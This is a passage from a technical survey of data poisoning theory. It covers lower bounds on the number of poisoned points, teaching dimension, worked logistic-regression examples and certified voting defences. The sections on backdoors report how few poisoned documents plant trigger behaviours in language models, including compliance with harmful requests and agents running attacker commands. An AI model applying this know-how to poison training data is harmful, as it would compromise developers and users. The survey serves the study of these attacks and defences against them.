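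### The threshold as a limit of the loss comparison

Lu and colleagues note as a drawback that the loss-comparison bound is hard to compute for logistic regression. Using one family of comparison models avoids the search for the largest loss difference and leads directly to the reachability threshold.

The comparison model is a slightly shrunken copy of the target, θ = (1 − δ) · θₚ, where δ is small and positive. An example with margin m under the target has margin (1 − δ) · m under the copy. As before, the penalty is C · R(θ) with R(θ) = ½‖θ‖².

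1. On one clean point, the target's loss exceeds the copy's by about δ · m · ℓ′(m). Summed over the clean set, this is δ · N · A.
2. The penalty function R is lower for the copy by about δ · ‖θₚ‖². The excess E(θ) is therefore about δ · N · (A + C‖θₚ‖²).
3. The copy's loss can exceed the target's by at most 0.2785 · δ/(1 − δ) on any example, which follows from the convexity of logistic loss. Subtracting the copy's advantage in the penalty leaves an offset G(θ) of about δ · (0.2785 − C‖θₚ‖²).
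4. In the ratio E(θ)/G(θ) the factor δ cancels. As δ goes to zero, the bound becomes

n ≥ N · (A + C‖θₚ‖²) / (0.2785 − C‖θₚ‖²).

Without a penalty, this is n ≥ N · A/0.2785, the threshold of Lu and colleagues. With a penalty, it becomes n ≥ N · (A + C‖θₚ‖²)/(0.2785 − C‖θₚ‖²), because the attacker has to overcome the clean data's share of the penalty and each poisoning point adds a further share. If A and C‖θₚ‖² are both 0.1, the penalty raises the required poisoning ratio n/N from about 0.36 to about 1.12.

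The formula depends only on the target's margins on the clean data and the length of its weight vector, so it would give a valid lower bound for each exact target in the logistic regression experiments of Suya and colleagues, though some of the bounds might be zero. For hinge loss, the same steps give the formula with 1 in place of 0.2785.

The denominator also limits which models are attainable. Under logistic loss, if C‖θₚ‖² is above 0.2785, the penalty outweighs anything a poisoning point can contribute, and no training set produces the target. For hinge loss the limit is 1, so with C = 0.01 no SVM can have a weight vector longer than 10. Comparison with the all-zero model gave a looser limit of 14.1.

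Shrinking by a larger amount does not improve the bound. Because the loss is convex, the excess grows at most in proportion to δ, while the offset grows at least in proportion to it. This assumes that some possible example has the ideal margin of about 1.28. When features are unrestricted, no other comparison model gives a better bound either, because the attacker can reproduce the target with any whole number of points that satisfies the formula by placing identical poisoning points along the direction N · g_c + (N + n) · C · θₚ. The two lower bounds are then equal.

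The two bounds can differ when features are bounded. Shrinking the target tests only whether the training data support a weight vector of that length, and gives little information about its direction. A target with small weights can make many errors on the clean data and still have a threshold of zero, because its correct predictions offset those errors in A. If the attacker cannot use extreme features, comparing the target with the clean model, or with a model between the two, may still give a positive bound. For pixel data, it makes sense to compute both bounds and use the higher one.

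The threshold still holds for neural networks when the general loss comparison does not, because its derivation assumes less about training. The general comparison requires training to find a model with the lowest possible objective. The shrunken copies can be arbitrarily close to the target, so comparing with them requires only that no nearby model has a lower objective. For a network, one can shrink just the final layer. If training penalises that layer's weights, the layer's squared length enters the formula as ‖θₚ‖² does here, and a threshold computed without it is lower than necessary.

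### With no clean data

When there are no clean points, the attacker builds the entire training set, as a teacher would. The smallest number of examples that makes a learner return a given model is the model's teaching dimension, a concept from 1990s learning theory. For example, a learner might choose among the thresholds 1 to 11 for the integers 1 to 10, where numbers below the threshold are labelled −1 and the rest +1. Two examples, 8 labelled −1 and 9 labelled +1, are enough to teach it the threshold 9.

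That definition assumes a learner that keeps every model consistent with the data. If the threshold can be any real number, no finite set of examples leaves such a learner with only one threshold. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, by Liu and Zhu, extends the concept to learners that minimise a loss plus a penalty, and so return a single model.

The same logistic constant appears there. Liu and Zhu also take the inner product of the zero-gradient condition with the target, and find that one example can contribute at most the maximum of t/(1 + e^t), which is W(1/e) ≈ 0.2785. For models without a bias, they prove that the teaching dimension is

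- λ‖θₚ‖²/0.2785, rounded up, for logistic regression
- λ‖θₚ‖², rounded up, for an SVM
- 1 for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the weights.

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1 and a squared length of 10, the teacher needs 36 examples for logistic regression and 10 for an SVM. These can all be identical, as in the poisoning construction, but they lie along the target itself because there is no clean gradient to cancel, only the penalty to overcome. In ridge regression, the single example's y must overshoot the target's prediction, in either direction, by just enough to offset the penalty.

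Liu and Zhu add the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² once to the sum of the losses, whereas Suya and colleagues in effect add C · R(θ) once per example. In Liu and Zhu's convention, the penalty stays fixed as the teacher adds examples, so enough examples can teach any target. In Suya and colleagues' convention, the penalty grows with each example. A single example then teaches the target to a logistic learner if C‖θₚ‖² is at most 0.2785, but no number of examples will if it is higher.

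In Liu and Zhu's convention, the argument from gradients also covers a mixture of clean and added data. For logistic regression it gives

n ≥ (N · A + λ‖θₚ‖²) / 0.2785.

Setting λ to zero gives the threshold of Lu and colleagues, and setting N to zero gives the teaching dimension.

An unpenalized bias makes teaching slightly harder because its gradient has to cancel separately. Liu and Zhu cancel it with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and their total for logistic regression or an SVM exceeds the lower bound by at most one. If the teacher needs to teach only the decision boundary, not the exact weights, one example is enough for either learner without a bias, and two are enough with a bias.

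These results cover only linear learners and exact teaching. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) studies a nonlinear learner, for which a finite training set cannot always produce the target exactly. It therefore defines an ε-approximate teaching dimension, for which the learner only has to come close to the target.

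## What makes the minimum large or small

With one feature and 100 clean points, the bounds from the two preceding sections become short sums. This makes it easy to find the true minimum and see why it changes with the target or the data.

A point's signed feature is its label times its feature. It is +1 for 90 of the clean points and −1 for the other 10. The model has a single weight w, with no intercept or penalty, and training minimises logistic loss. The margin on a point is w times its signed feature, so any positive w classifies the 90 correctly and any negative w classifies the 10 correctly.

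Write σ(w) for 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The gradients of the clean points then add up to

100 · σ(w) − 90.

The gradients of the clean points sum to zero when σ(w) = 0.9, so training on the clean data returns w = ln 9, about 2.20. The attacker wants w = −1, which misclassifies 90 of the 100 points. At that weight the clean gradients sum to −63.1, so raising w would lower the clean loss. To hold the weight at −1, the gradients of the poisoning points must sum to +63.1.

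### From 75 points to 227

The loss comparison, with w = 0 as the comparison model, gives a lower bound of about 75 poisoned points. The target's total loss on the clean data is 121.3, which is 52.0 more than the 69.3 of w = 0. Because w = 0 has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693, on every example, each poisoned point can reduce that difference by at most 0.693, and 52.0 / 0.693 is about 75.

Comparison models closer to the target give higher bounds. The last column below is for an attacker whose signed features must lie between −1 and 1.

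| Comparison weight | Excess | Bound, any features | Bound, limited features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 9 (clean model) | 88.8 | 0 | 44.6 |
| 0 | 52.0 | 75.0 | 136.9 |
| −0.5 | 28.9 | 153.6 | 179.8 |
| −0.9 | 6.2 | 211.8 | 222.7 |
| approaching −1 | approaching 0 | 226.6 | 234.6 |

The excess shrinks down the table, but the maximum amount that one poisoning point can cancel shrinks faster, so the bound rises. In the limit, it equals the gradient bound, 63.1/0.2785 = 226.6, so the attacker needs at least 227 points.

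Here, 227 poisoning points are enough. A poisoning point with signed feature −a has margin a under the target, so it supplies a/(1 + e^a). As before, this is at most 0.2785, reached at a ≈ 1.28. The required total is 63.1. At that position, 226 points supply only 62.9, while 227 supply 63.2. Moving all 227 to a signed feature of about −1.21 lowers the total to exactly 63.1, and training then returns w = −1.

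The last poisoned point changes the classifier very little. With 226 points at the best position, training returns a weight of about −0.998, so an attacker needs one more only to match the target parameters exactly.

All 227 points are identical, as in the general construction. Koh and colleagues had shown that two distinct poisoning points are often sufficient to produce a target classifier, but Lu and colleagues point out that the poisoning ratio may still be large, because the attacker may have to repeat those points many times.

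### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose first that signed features must lie between −1 and 1. The attacker can no longer use −1.28, and the best remaining position is −1, where each point supplies 0.269. The minimum rises from 227 to 235. A simple count confirms it. When every point has a signed feature of +1 or −1, training returns the w for which σ(w) equals the share of +1s. For w = −1 that share is 26.9 per cent, and 90 points are 26.9 per cent of 334.6, so the attacker has to add 234.6 points to the original 100. (With 235 whole points, the signed feature is very slightly smaller in size than 1.)

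The attacker needs many more poisoned points when feature size is more tightly limited. The minimum is 335 if signed features cannot exceed 0.5 in size, and 1,329 if they cannot exceed 0.1. Raising the limit above 1.28 doesn't reduce the minimum, since the attacker has no use for larger features with this target.

When feature values are limited, comparing the target with the clean model alone gives a lower bound of 45 poisoning points, less than a fifth of the true minimum. The bound is low because a single poisoning point with a signed feature of −1, where the clean model has a loss of 2.30 and the target a loss of 0.31, could cancel almost 2 units of the target's excess loss. When feature values are unlimited, the loss difference has no maximum, so this comparison gives no bound.

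The choice of target matters far more than the limits on features. For a target of w = +1, the gradient on the clean data is only −16.9, and one outlier with a signed feature of about −16.9 cancels it. The target misclassifies that outlier badly, so the slope of the logistic loss there is close to −1 and the outlier's gradient is almost as large in magnitude as its feature.

Outliers don't help an attacker who wants w = −1. This is because only points with a negative signed feature push the weight down, and w = −1 classifies all of those correctly. If signed features must lie between −1 and 1, an attacker who wants w = +1 can't use outliers either, but 24 points are still enough, compared with 235 for w = −1.

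In this example, w = +1 makes the same predictions as the clean model, but less confidently. Its total loss on the clean data is 41.3, not far above the clean model's 32.5. Suya and colleagues similarly conclude from their attack's convergence guarantee that a target with a lower loss on the clean data is easier to reach.

A weight of larger magnitude in the wrong direction takes more poisoned points to produce. The minimum is 561 for w = −2, although this model makes exactly the same predictions as w = −1. Its errors are more confident, so the poisoned points must offset a stronger pull from the clean data. The minimum number of points needed to change the predictions, whatever the weight, is a separate question. The best position for a poisoning point is −0.64 for w = −2, so limiting signed features to between −1 and 1 does not change the minimum for this target.

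The quality of the clean data has only a moderate effect on the minimum. If 99 of the 100 points had a signed feature of +1, instead of 90, the minimum for w = −1 would rise from 227 to 259. With 60 such points, it would fall to 119.

Changing the loss has a larger effect. Under hinge loss the clean model is w = 1, and the attacker can move it to w = −1 by adding 81 points with a signed feature of −1, because these and the 10 clean points already there outnumber the 90 on the other side by one. With 80 added points the two sides balance, and every weight between −1 and 1 has the same loss. Logistic regression therefore needs almost three times as many poisoning points as an SVM for this target.

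Finally, doubling the clean data in the same mix gives 180 points with a signed feature of +1 and 20 with −1. The clean gradient at w = −1 doubles, but the most that one poisoning point can contribute to the gradient stays the same. The minimum therefore rises from 227 to 454, and the poisoning ratio stays at about 2.27.

### A fixed ratio or a fixed count

The effect of doubling is general. If the clean set grows and its mix stays the same, the target's excess over any comparison model grows in proportion to N. Write it as N · e, where e is the average excess per clean point. The offset G, the most that one poisoning point can cancel, does not depend on N. The bound is therefore

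n ≥ N · e / G,

and the attacker needs at least a fixed ratio, e/G, whenever some comparison model has a positive e and a finite G. Every new batch of clean data counts against the target, so the attacker has to match every batch with more poison. For w = −1 and a million clean points, the minimum is about 2.27 million.

The minimum has to grow with the number of clean points, N, only if G is finite. With unlimited features, a single outlier produces w = +1 for any N, but its signed feature must be −16.9 for 100 clean points, −33.8 for 200 and about −169,000 for a million. If signed features must lie between −1 and 1, the attacker can't compensate for more clean data by making one point more extreme, and the minimum rises from 24 points to 47 when the clean data double.

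Some target classifiers don't increase the loss on the clean data, and for them the number of poisoned points can stay fixed as the clean dataset grows, without any extreme points. For instance, if the example has a second feature that is zero in every clean point, that feature's weight has no effect on the clean loss. An attacker can then add 11 points whose first feature is 0 and whose second feature is 1, ten labeled +1 and one labeled −1. Training leaves the first weight at ln 9 and sets the second to ln 10, about 2.30. Predictions on the clean points don't change, but when the second feature is 1, it outweighs a first feature of −1 and changes the prediction to +1.

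This is a small backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Eleven poisoned points produce it whether there are 100 clean points or 100 million. Two would be enough if the attacker gave one a second feature of 1 and the label +1, and the other a second feature of about 0.155 and the label −1. The loss comparison gives only a bound of zero here, because the target's excess is never positive.

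Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that one point can be enough to plant a backdoor in a regularised linear classifier, even if the attacker has not seen the clean data. For an SVM, the length r of the poisoning point must satisfy

r > ½ · (NτR + √(N²τ²R² + 4/c)).

Here R is the length of the longest clean point, c is the weight that training puts on the losses relative to the penalty, and τ is an upper limit on the size of the cosine between any clean point and the poisoning point. When τ is positive, the required length grows roughly in proportion to N, much like the outlier for w = +1. When τ is zero, no clean point has a component in the poisoned direction, and the condition becomes r > 1/√c, which does not depend on N. In that case, Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the poisoned and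 clean models behave identically on clean data.

Their attack is meant to produce a behaviour and doesn't require particular weights, so the theorem doesn't give the minimum for a named target. The same is true of earlier theory they summarise, on linear classifiers whose clean data occupy only some of the available dimensions. In that theory, the number of poisoning points depends on the dimension and on how reliable the backdoor must be but not on N, though it can still be large.

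In practice, a few clean points may use a direction, and the attacker then again needs a fixed ratio of poisoned to clean points, though that ratio may be tiny. Suppose that one clean point in a million has a first feature of 0, a second feature of 1 and the label −1. To get a second weight of ln 10, the attacker needs ten points with the label +1 for every such clean point. That is 10 points for a million clean ones and 1,000 for a hundred million. A penalty that training applies once per example has a similar effect, because the total penalty on the second weight grows with the number of clean points. Someone who tests only a modest range of N could easily mistake a very small ratio for a constant count.

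### Backdoors in language models

The largest test of fixed numbers of poisoned points used language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 of these models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The researchers came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the Alan Turing Institute, a British institute for data science and AI.

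The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They ran each of the 24 configurations three times.

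At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. They made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If the poisoned share had to stay constant, and 250 documents were only just enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400.

These counts place the minimum between 101 and 250 documents at each size. The minimum could have grown by up to two and a half times while the clean text grew about 22-fold, so it is best described as "near-constant". The experiment rules out a minimum proportional to the amount of clean text over this range, but it doesn't rule out slow growth.

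In the main comparison, the larger models were also trained on more text. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could hide some dilution of the poisoned examples by the extra clean data. The runs with half and twice the text avoid this problem, but they cover only a fourfold range of text at two model sizes.

In fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant, Souly and colleagues covered a wider range of clean data, from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model throughout. The number of poisoned samples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The poisoned samples taught the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the researchers always included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals. Only the amount of ordinary, harmless instruction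 data grew independently of the poison. This design favoured the result, though, because such data do little to make the model unlearn the backdoor.

These findings are unsurprising given the formula. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so a backdoored model can predict it about as well as a model without the backdoor. The average excess e is therefore close to zero, so adding more clean text hardly raises the lower bound.

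However, it does not prove them, because a lower bound near zero cannot show that 250 documents are enough or explain why 100 are too few. The general bound also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, and it concerns one specific model rather than a behaviour.

The formula leaves out the batching and timing of poisoned data, which mattered in other experiments from the same study. Souly and colleagues resumed training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied how they distributed the poison. When they put more poisoned samples in each batch, the attack required more of them in total. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, however many poisoned samples each update includes. After the poisoning ended, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The lowest point of a training objective depends only on which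 examples are in the data, so a theory of that lowest point cannot explain either effect.

In its account of the work, Anthropic says it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex behaviour in a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice, and it had to survive all the clean training that followed.

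With 0.1 per cent of the corpus poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20 per cent of test prompts containing the trigger. That share was 0.8 per cent with 0.01 per cent of the corpus poisoned (about 50,000 documents), and 1.4 per cent with 0.0005 per cent poisoned (2,500 documents). Hu and colleagues attribute the higher result at the lowest rate to noise, since they trained only one model at each rate.

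The figure of 250 documents is not universal. Even 2,500 had little effect on this behaviour, though part of the difference may come from the later clean training, which was not applied to the gibberish backdoor. The follow-up cannot show whether an attack needs a certain number of documents or a certain share of the corpus, because every model had the same 100 billion tokens and the two therefore varied together. It does isolate the effect of model size. With the same corpus and the same poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, success with a different trigger rose from 13.1 per cent for the smallest model to 92.7 per cent for the largest. Larger models can evidently be easier to backdoor with the same data, so size may well account for some of the constancy that Souly and colleagues found.

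The near-constant count also prompted Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, to analyse a single artificial neuron trained on two overlapping clouds of points. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one class by a distance α in a chosen trigger direction and changes the labels of the shifted points. The attack's success depends on π · α² if the neuron is linear, and on π · α⁴ if it also has a quadratic term that has learned the trigger direction. If π falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong to work equally well on the linear neuron, and about 3.2 times as strong on the other. In both cases, accuracy on clean data is unchanged to first order in π.

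Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the near-constant count, but it explains only part of the effect. If the trigger's strength α is fixed, π · α⁴ stays the same only if the ratio π does, so in their model the number of poisoned points must grow in proportion to the clean data. The attacker can keep the count fixed only by making the trigger stronger as the clean data grow, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger phrase throughout.

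The ratio is fixed because the clean points are noisy in every direction, including the trigger's. A model that responds to the trigger also responds to this noise, which adds error on every batch of clean data. According to the paper's formulas, the trigger can be weaker when the clean data vary less along its direction. (This contradicts the accompanying text, but the formula divides by the variance.) As that variance goes to zero, the setting approaches the empty direction of Peinemann and colleagues, where the number of poisoned points can stay fixed.

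An attacker who wants to make a language model worse at everything has no such direction to use. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law, C · ε^a. If C and a stay fixed, the number of corrupted tokens needed for a given amount of damage grows in proportion to the corpus. In their experiments, both changed with model size and training length, so the fraction alone does not determine the damage.

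For a smooth loss, Halder and colleagues prove that small amounts of poison generally do damage in proportion to ε². The 100-point example comes close to this. Adding one point at a signed feature of −1 raises the total clean loss by 0.042, and adding two raises it by 0.157, almost four times as much. The exponents in the language models were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but informative examples cause this, and they build a regression model in which the exponent depends on how much clean data there is for each feature. If only a few clean examples use a feature, one poisoned example can dominate its weight, and in one version of the model the damage grows as the square root of ε. If many clean examples use every feature, they dilute the poison, and the damage grows only in proportion to ε.

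## Forcing a wrong prediction instead of a named model

An attacker who wants wrong predictions can aim for any model that makes them, so the attacker needs only enough poisoning points to produce whichever of these models takes the fewest. A lower bound for one named target can be far above that number.

In the running example, any negative weight w reverses every prediction of the clean model. If signed features must lie between −1 and 1, producing w = −1 takes 235 poisoning points. But 81 points at −1 are enough to produce a weight of about −0.011, which reverses the same predictions.

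At w = 0, the logistic loss has the same slope for every point, so training returns a negative weight exactly when the signed features of all the points add up to less than zero. The clean points add up to +80, so 80 poisoned points are too few wherever the attacker puts them, and the minimum is 81. Moving an SVM to w = −1 also takes 81 points, so the large difference between the two learners disappears when the attacker cares only about the predictions.

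If feature values are unlimited, a single poisoned point with a signed feature below −80 is enough to force a wrong prediction. The most negative weight one point can produce is about −0.007, from a signed feature near −184, and moving the point further out brings the weight back towards zero. Reaching w = −1 still takes at least 227 points.

The models that take few poisoned points to produce only slightly favour the wrong label. At w = −0.011, logistic regression gives it a probability of 50.3 per cent. An attacker who wants that probability to be at least 73 per cent needs a weight of −1 or below, which again takes 235 points if features are limited. The minimum number of points therefore depends on which behaviour the attacker wants.

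A lower bound on the number of poisoned points needed to force a behaviour must hold for every model that shows it, so it is the smallest of the bounds for those models. This minimum is easy to find when the model has one weight, but with many parameters, finding it is the same kind of min-max problem that Suya and colleagues found hard for models that only need to be close to a target.

### Changing labels to flip one prediction

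Gupta and colleagues, in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who can change only training labels and wants one test point to receive a chosen label. They define robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test point the chosen label. Computing this number means finding the linear classifier that misclassifies the fewest training points under their original labels while giving the test point the chosen label.

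Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. An algorithm that always solved it quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these is vertex cover, which asks for the fewest vertices of a graph that touch every edge, and the proof translates it into a poisoning problem:

1. Each vertex becomes a training example with a single non-zero feature and the label −1.
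2. Each edge becomes an example with the label +1. It has the features of its two vertices and one extra feature.
3. The test point has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it to be negative.

The extra feature must then have a negative weight. An edge example can stay positive only if at least one of its vertices has a positive weight, which requires the attacker to change that vertex's label. The attacker makes the fewest changes by relabeling the vertices in a smallest vertex cover.

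The printed proof does not account for the bias term, although the theorem covers classifiers that have one. If every weight is 2 and the bias is −3, the edge examples score 3 while the vertex examples and the test point score −1, so the attacker does not need to change any labels, whatever the graph is. The theorem still holds, because adding enough copies of an all-zero example labeled +1 repairs the proof. The bias then cannot be negative unless the attacker changes the labels of all the copies.

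For small data sets, an integer program with one yes-or-no variable per training point finds the exact number. For larger ones, Gupta and colleagues split the training set at random into parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. The sum is a lower bound on the number for the whole set, because the best classifier for the whole set makes at least as many errors in each part as that part's own minimum.

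The bound is often weak because it allows a different classifier for each part. When a part has fewer points than features, a linear classifier can usually fit it whatever its labels, so the part adds nothing to the bound.

The upper bound is the number of original training points misclassified by a classifier trained on the original data plus many copies of the test point with the chosen label. Across 15 public data sets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1 to 31 per cent of the training labels. The average lower bound was below 1 on 11 of them.

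| Data set | Training points | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 4s | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 |
| Tweets (word counts) | 18,000 | 7.7 | 4,256 |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

The averages don't show the large differences between test points. On the census data the median lower bound was zero, but the bound was above 500 for 5 per cent of the test points.

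Even the exact robustness would differ from the number of label changes needed to alter a particular learner's prediction. The definition counts one label change for every clean training point that the final classifier misfits, whereas logistic regression and SVMs allow some errors. In the running example, a classifier with a negative weight misfits 90 clean points, so the robustness is 90. But 41 label changes are enough to reverse the predictions of either learner, because they leave 49 signed features of +1 and 51 of −1.

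The robustness can also underestimate how many labels must be changed for a particular learner, since several classifiers may fit the changed labels and the learner may pick one that keeps the test point's original prediction. Gupta and colleagues changed the labels that their upper bound identified, then retrained the classifier. The test point received the chosen label at least 93 per cent of the time on eight data sets, but only 17 to 61 per cent of the time on the other seven.

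They also ran IP-Relabel, an earlier method by Yang, Xu and Yu that uses knowledge of the learner. On one set of 6,920 sentences, it changed 67 labels on average and succeeded 61 per cent of the time. On the same set, the method of Gupta and colleagues changed an average of 1,758 labels and succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

### A threshold as a measure of difficulty

Xu and colleagues computed τ, the reachability threshold, for a network altered by one gradient step and tested how well it predicts which test images are hard to poison. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker replaced 1 per cent of the photographs with imperceptibly altered versions, kept their labels, and tried to get one test image assigned to a chosen wrong class. They ran the gradient matching attack eight times for each combination of 100 plane images and nine wrong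 classes, and it succeeded in 78.94 per cent of runs. It succeeded in all eight runs for 58.67 per cent of the 900 combinations, but in fewer than 40 per cent of runs for 17.44 per cent of combinations.

The clearest predictor of how hard an image was to attack was how consistently networks trained on clean data had classified it correctly throughout training. Among images of planes, attacks succeeded 47.28 per cent of the time on the 50 most consistent images and 93.83 per cent on the 50 least consistent. This measure failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with only 500 training images each. In one comparison there, the least consistent images were the hardest to poison.

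For each of the ten true classes, Xu and colleagues compared τ for the wrong classes that were hardest and easiest to induce. Mean τ ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.0034, or roughly 20 to 170 images, while the attacker had 500. In eight of the ten classes, the mean was higher for the harder wrong class, as expected.

Dogs and horses were the exceptions. For horses, the mean τ was 0.00081 for a wrong class that attacks induced 69 per cent of the time and 0.00123 for one they induced 87 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues point out that some classes, such as dogs, show little difference in success rate, which makes the order hard to predict, but this does not explain the result for horses, where the two rates differ by 18 percentage points. Individual values of τ also varied widely, with a standard deviation above the mean in all 20 groups.

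τ gives some information about relative difficulty, but it isn't a lower bound on the number of poisoned images needed to force the wrong prediction, because other parameters that mislabel the same image may have a threshold of zero. In a model with a single weight, a step away from the clean model has to cross zero to change the prediction, so it ends near the model that takes the fewest poisoned images to produce. But when there are millions of parameters, the gradient step follows the quickest way to change one prediction, and there is no reason to expect the resulting model to be the one that takes the fewest poisoned images.

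A low τ does not mean that an attack will work, either. On the ten most consistent images in another test, raising the budget from 1 to 5 per cent increased the success rate only from 64 to 73 per cent. On the ten least consistent, a budget of 0.1 per cent was enough for a 70 per cent success rate. The number of poisoned photographs was evidently not the main obstacle for the most consistent images, though an attacker free to alter the poisoned photographs visibly might do better.

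### Guaranteed counts from voting

Some defences come with a limit on the behaviour itself, whatever model training returns. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain one by training many models on separate parts of the data:

1. A fixed function of each training example (for images, the sum of the pixel values) assigns it to one of k parts. The assignment does not depend on any other example.
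2. A separate model trains on each part.
3. The k models vote on each test input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one example changes one part, and so at most one vote. Suppose 30 of 50 models vote for "truck" and 12 for "car", the runner-up. One changed vote can narrow the gap of 18 by at most 2, so nine changes can at most produce a tie. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order, so the prediction is certain to stay "truck" after up to nine changes if "truck" comes first, and after up to eight if "car" does.

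The proof assumes nothing about the loss or how well training minimises it, so it also covers neural networks. But training must always produce the same model from the same part, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

One experiment split MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, into 3,000 parts of about 20 images each and trained a model on each part. The individual models were right 49.54 per cent of the time, but their combined vote was right 93.36 per cent of the time. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and guaranteed to stay correct if up to 509 training images were added or removed.

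The guarantees are much smaller when a model needs more data to learn. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the vote was right on 70.16 per cent of the test images, and half of the images were safe against nine changes. Using more parts can raise the guarantee, up to a limit of k/2 for k parts, but it leaves each model with less data. With 250 parts, half of the images were safe against only five changes. With 1,000, the vote was right on fewer than half of the images even without an attack.

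By this count, changing a label is one removal and one addition, so nine changes cover only four label changes. Levine and Feizi have a second version for attackers who can only change labels. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and a changed label affects only one part. On CIFAR-10, this version tolerated 392 label changes for half of the test images. On the 13,007 images of 1s and 7s that Suya and colleagues attacked by adding points, a specialised form classified 95.5 per cent of test images correctly, and 5,952 label changes could not alter any of those correct predictions.

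These guarantees apply only to the voting system, not to a single network trained on all the data. They are also lower limits, so an attack may need many more changes than the guarantee covers. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), by Wang, Levine and Feizi, raises the guaranteed numbers by using each example to train more than one model.

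### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a general limit on how much poisoning any defence can tolerate. They conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs s clean examples to classify a given test input correctly, then no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than N/s additions and removals, up to a constant factor.

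The rule is easy to see when a learner can only memorise. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs whose labels are unrelated. A learner can learn an input's label only from examples of that input, so s is about 1,000. Among 50,000 training examples, each input appears about 50 times. By replacing the 50 or so copies of one input, the attacker can remove all information about its label from the training data.

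Wang and colleagues prove the rule for this case and for one in which the learner only has to match groups of inputs to class names. They support it with a more general argument about two data distributions that require different predictions. If the distributions differ by a total variation distance δ (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event), a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing about δ · N examples.

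The argument does not establish the rule in general, because telling the distributions apart can take many more than 1/δ examples. This happens when labels are noisy, and no single constant then makes the conjecture true. Suppose there is only one input, labelled +1 in 51 per cent of cases. A majority vote needs about 4,100 clean examples to identify the likelier label with 90 per cent probability. With a million examples, N/s is about 240, but the +1s lead by about 20,000, and the attacker has to add or remove that many examples to overturn the vote. The ratio between these two numbers grows as the labels approach an even split.

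Wang and colleagues also present a proof that, for classes with Gaussian distributions, a learner needs at least a certain number of clean examples, but confirming the conjecture would require showing that about that many are enough.

If the rule holds for a task, Deep Partition Aggregation with the most efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, because splitting the data into parts of about s examples gives about N/s votes. A learner that needs less data then gives a stronger guarantee. When Wang and colleagues also trained the voting models on randomly altered copies of their images, the number of changes the system tolerated roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on a set of traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

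### Error rates for the best possible learner

Learning theorists ask what share of test points an attacker can make the best possible learner misclassify under the worst possible data distribution. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sees the test point and then replaces up to a share η of the training examples, so the replacements can differ for each test point. The error rate is the share of test points for which some permitted set of replacements causes a mistake.

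The best achievable error rate depends on the VC dimension d of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with a bias, d is the number of features plus one. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if some classifier in the family makes no errors on clean data, the best achievable error rate is proportional to d · η when d · η is small.

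Rare inputs sometimes make an error of this size unavoidable. Suppose d inputs each have probability η/2 and can carry any combination of labels. Each then appears about ηN/2 times in the training set, few enough for the attacker to replace every copy of it. The learner can then only guess its label, and these inputs make up a fraction dη/2 of test points.

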